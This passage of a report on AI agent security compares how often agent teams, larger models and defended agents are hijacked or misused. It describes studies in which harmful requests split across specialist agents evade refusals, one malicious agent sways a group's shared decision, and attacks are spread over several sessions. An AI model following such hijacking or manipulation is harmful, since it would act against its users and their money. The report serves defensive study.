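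|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and one worker, three versions | 3.0–5.0% | 14.4–25.0% | 2.3–4.5% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists who all communicate | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

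Most teams were more vulnerable than the single agent, but the number of agents doesn't predict the risk well. In programming, going from two specialists to four lowered the rate. The desktop figures are rough because that test had only 44 harmful requests, so a rate of 4.5% means two successes.

Hagag and colleagues think the main problem is that specialists see only fragments of a request. A browser specialist might be told to fill in one box, which looks harmless without the rest of the plan. With specialists, GPT-4o refused 40–45% of the harmful browser requests at the planning stage, compared with 75% when it worked alone. The same teams completed slightly more of the legitimate tasks, so a developer who measured only usefulness would have seen an improvement.

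The model mattered too. Two specialists raised the browser rate from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL, but GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every arrangement. In *ORBIT* (2026), which reuses some of Hagag and colleagues' results, safety training was the strongest predictor of how safe a model was.

All of these attacks came from a malicious user, so the results may not apply well to hijacking. A coordinator breaks up a user's harmful request as part of its job, but planted text may reach a single specialist intact. No study seems to have compared one agent with several under indirect injection on the same model.

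Extra agents can also help by correcting one another. In *MESA* (2026), attacks on messages between customer-service agents succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents worked in a chain and 10% when they could all communicate. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studied groups in which one malicious agent tries to sway a shared decision. Increasing the number of honest agents from four to eight generally reduced the malicious agent's success, although putting that agent at the centre of the network roughly doubled it. This protection depends on agents checking or outvoting each other. If each agent can send money by itself, a larger group gives an attacker more agents to target.

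### Are more capable models safer?

A more capable model might recognise more attacks, which would lower p as agents take on harder work. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, tended to be hijacked less, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between score and attack success rate was −0.31, and a correlation at least that strong would occur about 30% of the time if there were no real relationship.

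Capability could still matter despite that result. With only 13 models, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance. A moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Still, capability is a poor guide to how secure any particular model is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

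The pattern is clearer among models from one developer. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Results from the 2025 competition had supported a similar conclusion. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

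*AgentCanary* suggests that larger models may resist some attacks better, but not others. Across all its categories, the rate of harmful outcomes was 54.5% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested and 43.5% for the largest. For attacks spread over several sessions, the rate was 61.0% for the smallest and 62.4% for the largest. Larger models may be better at spotting a single bad instruction but no better at connecting harmless-looking steps.

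Newer models resist familiar attacks much better. When Guo and colleagues used one fixed attack text in coding tasks, it succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4, 0.6% against GPT-5.6, and never against Claude Opus 5. But an attacker trained only on the older GPT-4o later succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a third of 30 test cases where three standard attack texts had all failed. The near-zero scores for the newest models may also depend partly on the attack used.

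Greater capability can make attacks on an agent succeed less often but do more damage when they succeed. In CAISI's early tests, the agent rarely completed a ransom attack that required many steps. A more capable agent would probably complete more of those steps once hijacked.

### Can developers keep the damage from growing?

Security threats do not necessarily grow as an agent becomes more complex, because some additions make it safer. For example, a tool for searching the user's sent mail makes an email agent more complex but lets it check whether an approval is forged.

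Developers can also confine a complex agent with rules that don't depend on how an attack unfolds. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence that tracks where each value came from. None of *AgentLAB*'s multi-step attacks succeeded against any of the three models tested with this defence. Spreading an attack over several steps changes when the agent reads the malicious text, but not where that text came from. The protected agents completed 41–47% of their tasks while under attack, which is low for a working product, though other defences that stopped every attack did worse. The test was also limited to attacks fixed in advance.

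Such rules may get harder to enforce as systems grow. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) models teams of 5 to 20 agents. The rules reduced usefulness less in larger teams, but the estimated overhead of enforcing them rose with the number of connections. If every agent can communicate with every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

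Human review is harder to expand. The Frontier Model Forum points out that checking each output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel and influence one another. A company that adds agents without adding limits in code will therefore depend more on the models' own resistance to attacks.

The amount of damage is easier to control, because it depends on permissions more than on complexity. The Forum notes that potential damage grows with the trust and permissions a user grants. An agent whose 50 tools can only read public data can do little damage, while a simple agent with full access to a bank account could lose all the money in it. If one overall spending limit covers every payment, a company can add tools and agents without raising the most it could lose through payments.
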